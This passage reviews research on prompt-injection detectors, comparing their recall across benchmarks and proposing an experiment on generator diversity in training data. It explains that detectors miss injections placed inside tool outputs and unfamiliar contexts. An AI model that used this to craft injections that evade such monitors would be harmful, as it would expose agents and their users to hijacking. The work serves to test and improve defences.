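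Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier rely less on the source of its data, such as giving some examples more weight. The methods changed overall accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to removing the gap. Deleting 14 of the shortcuts he identified changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. For that reason, he doesn't claim the shortcuts caused the gap. These results suggest that adjusting existing data is a poor substitute for better data, but they don't show that data from more generators would be better.

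Fomin warns that his test understates the loss in real use when the datasets share a methodology. Shared artefacts inflate a detector's score in the leave-one-generator-out test for much the same reason. If one model generated several of the datasets, leaving out one of them would still leave that model's style in the training data.

### Cross-source tests and the form of the input

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) applied the idea of a cross-source test to 15 released prompt-injection detectors, using three public benchmarks. BIPIA inserts attacks into e-mails, tables and answers about code, while AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents that use tools. τ-bench contains no injections, so Liu added attacks from InjecAgent to product names.

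The table gives the recall of six detectors, with each threshold set to flag 1% of the benign texts in that test.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

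The best detector on BIPIA was almost useless on AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, the rank correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench.

PIGuard's published training data help explain its results, because they contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including e-mails with attacks already inserted. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found no exact copies of the test half in PIGuard's data. Yet restricting the test to that half reduced PIGuard's recall only from 97.9% to 95.1%. Liu attributes this to the two halves having a common origin and being inserted into the same kinds of text. Keeping individual attacks out of training therefore did little to make the test independent.

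PIGuard's training data also include 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts instead of text inside a tool's output. In τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of these attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack's exact words did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no exact overlap between the benchmarks and the training sources checked. Horizon-Labs's developers had trained it on attacks placed in documents and tool responses.

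The comparison between detectors is less conclusive than the one within PIGuard, because the detectors also differ in size and design. But the two comparisons together suggest that the form of the training examples can matter more than the wording of the attacks. If they write only short prompts, eight generators may prepare a detector for tool outputs no better than one does. A leave-one-generator-out test wouldn't reveal this, because the left-out generator would write short prompts too.

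Ant Group's cross-source test has the same limitation. Before testing, the developers extracted each injection from its tool output and presented it as a separate request, the form their detector was trained on. The test therefore measures whether the detector recognises attacks from other sources, but not whether it can find them in an unfamiliar context such as tool output.

A cross-source test can also show that a detector fails without showing why. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested Attention Tracker, a detector that its developers had tuned on examples written by GPT-4. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset, a collection of single prompts, and 0.57 on AgentDojo. The drop is not clear evidence of single-generator bias, because AgentDojo differs from the GPT-4 examples in form as well as authorship. A new method that used the same synthetic examples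 scored 0.05 higher on AgentDojo and 0.11 higher on InjecAgent, so the choice of classifier also accounts for part of the failure.

| Test | What the developer leaves out | What else changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-generator-out | One generator's texts | Little, if the pipeline stays the same | Shared artefacts and missing attack types |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One dataset | Topic, format, attack type and author | A generator that wrote several datasets |
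| Cross-source | Everything from the training process | Usually all of these | The cause of a failure |

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would vary the number of generators and the source of the benign texts separately. Each detector could learn from 8,000 attacks and 8,000 benign texts. One, two, four or eight generators from different providers would write the attacks in equal shares, using the same attack types, instructions and form of input. People would write the benign texts in half of the experiment, and the same generators would write them as matched hard negatives in the other half.

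The choice of generator could easily obscure the effect of the number of generators. In the single-generator condition, the researcher should therefore train eight detectors, one for each generator. The two- and four-generator conditions could each use eight different combinations, chosen so that every generator appears equally often. The condition with all eight generators could use eight different samples of their texts. Repeating this for both sources of benign text would require 64 detectors (8 per condition × 4 conditions × 2 sources), which is practical if the detectors are small.

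The researcher would then test every detector on three sets of attacks:

- attacks by a ninth generator, from a provider absent from the training data
- attacks written by people, including some types that generators often refuse to write
- real attacks collected after training

If the researcher collected only real attacks that an existing filter had caught, the test would omit the attacks that are hardest to detect. Having people label a random sample of traffic would be better, although this is expensive when attacks are rare. User reports could provide additional cases.

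The main result should be recall at a fixed false positive rate, because detectors with different thresholds are otherwise hard to compare. Recall can depend heavily on the rate chosen. A detector in *PromptShield* (2025) caught 95.40% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, 65.55% at 0.1% and 53.68% at 0.05%. Differences between training sets that are too small to see at 1% might matter at the lower rates that busy services need.

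Measuring a low false positive rate reliably requires many benign texts. A rate of 1% means ten false alarms in 1,000 texts, or 100 in 10,000. The researcher should set each threshold on one sample of ordinary traffic and check it on another. Liu set thresholds on the same benign texts used for testing, which slightly favours the detectors. The researcher should also report the false positive rate on harmless machine-written text separately, to show whether a detector only recognises machine writing.

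### What each position predicts

The positions disagree most clearly about human-written attacks and about what happens when the generators write the benign texts too.

| Position | Benign training texts by people | Benign training texts by the same generators |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing reduces the bias | Recall rises on all three tests, mostly between one and four generators | Recall starts higher and rises less, mainly through attack types that one generator omitted |
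| Shared artefacts remain | Recall is good on the unseen generator but poor on human attacks, even with eight generators | Recall on human attacks is higher, whatever the number of generators |
| Controlling authorship is enough | One generator does poorly on human attacks, and mixing only partly corrects this | One generator does about as well as eight |
| Detectors hardly use style | Recall barely changes with the number of generators | The results are about the same as with benign texts by people |

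More than one position could be partly right. If mixing generators helped only when people wrote the benign texts, it would be because mixing dilutes each generator's style, and matched pairs could do the same. If it helped equally in both halves, better coverage of attack types would be the more likely reason. The researcher could check by repeating the comparison with only the attack types that all eight generators had written, and if the benefit disappeared, coverage was the cause.

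If the best of the eight single-generator detectors matched the detector trained on all eight generators, the choice of generator would matter more than how many were used. Mixing might still be sensible, because a developer can't easily tell in advance which generator will work best against attacks that don't yet exist.
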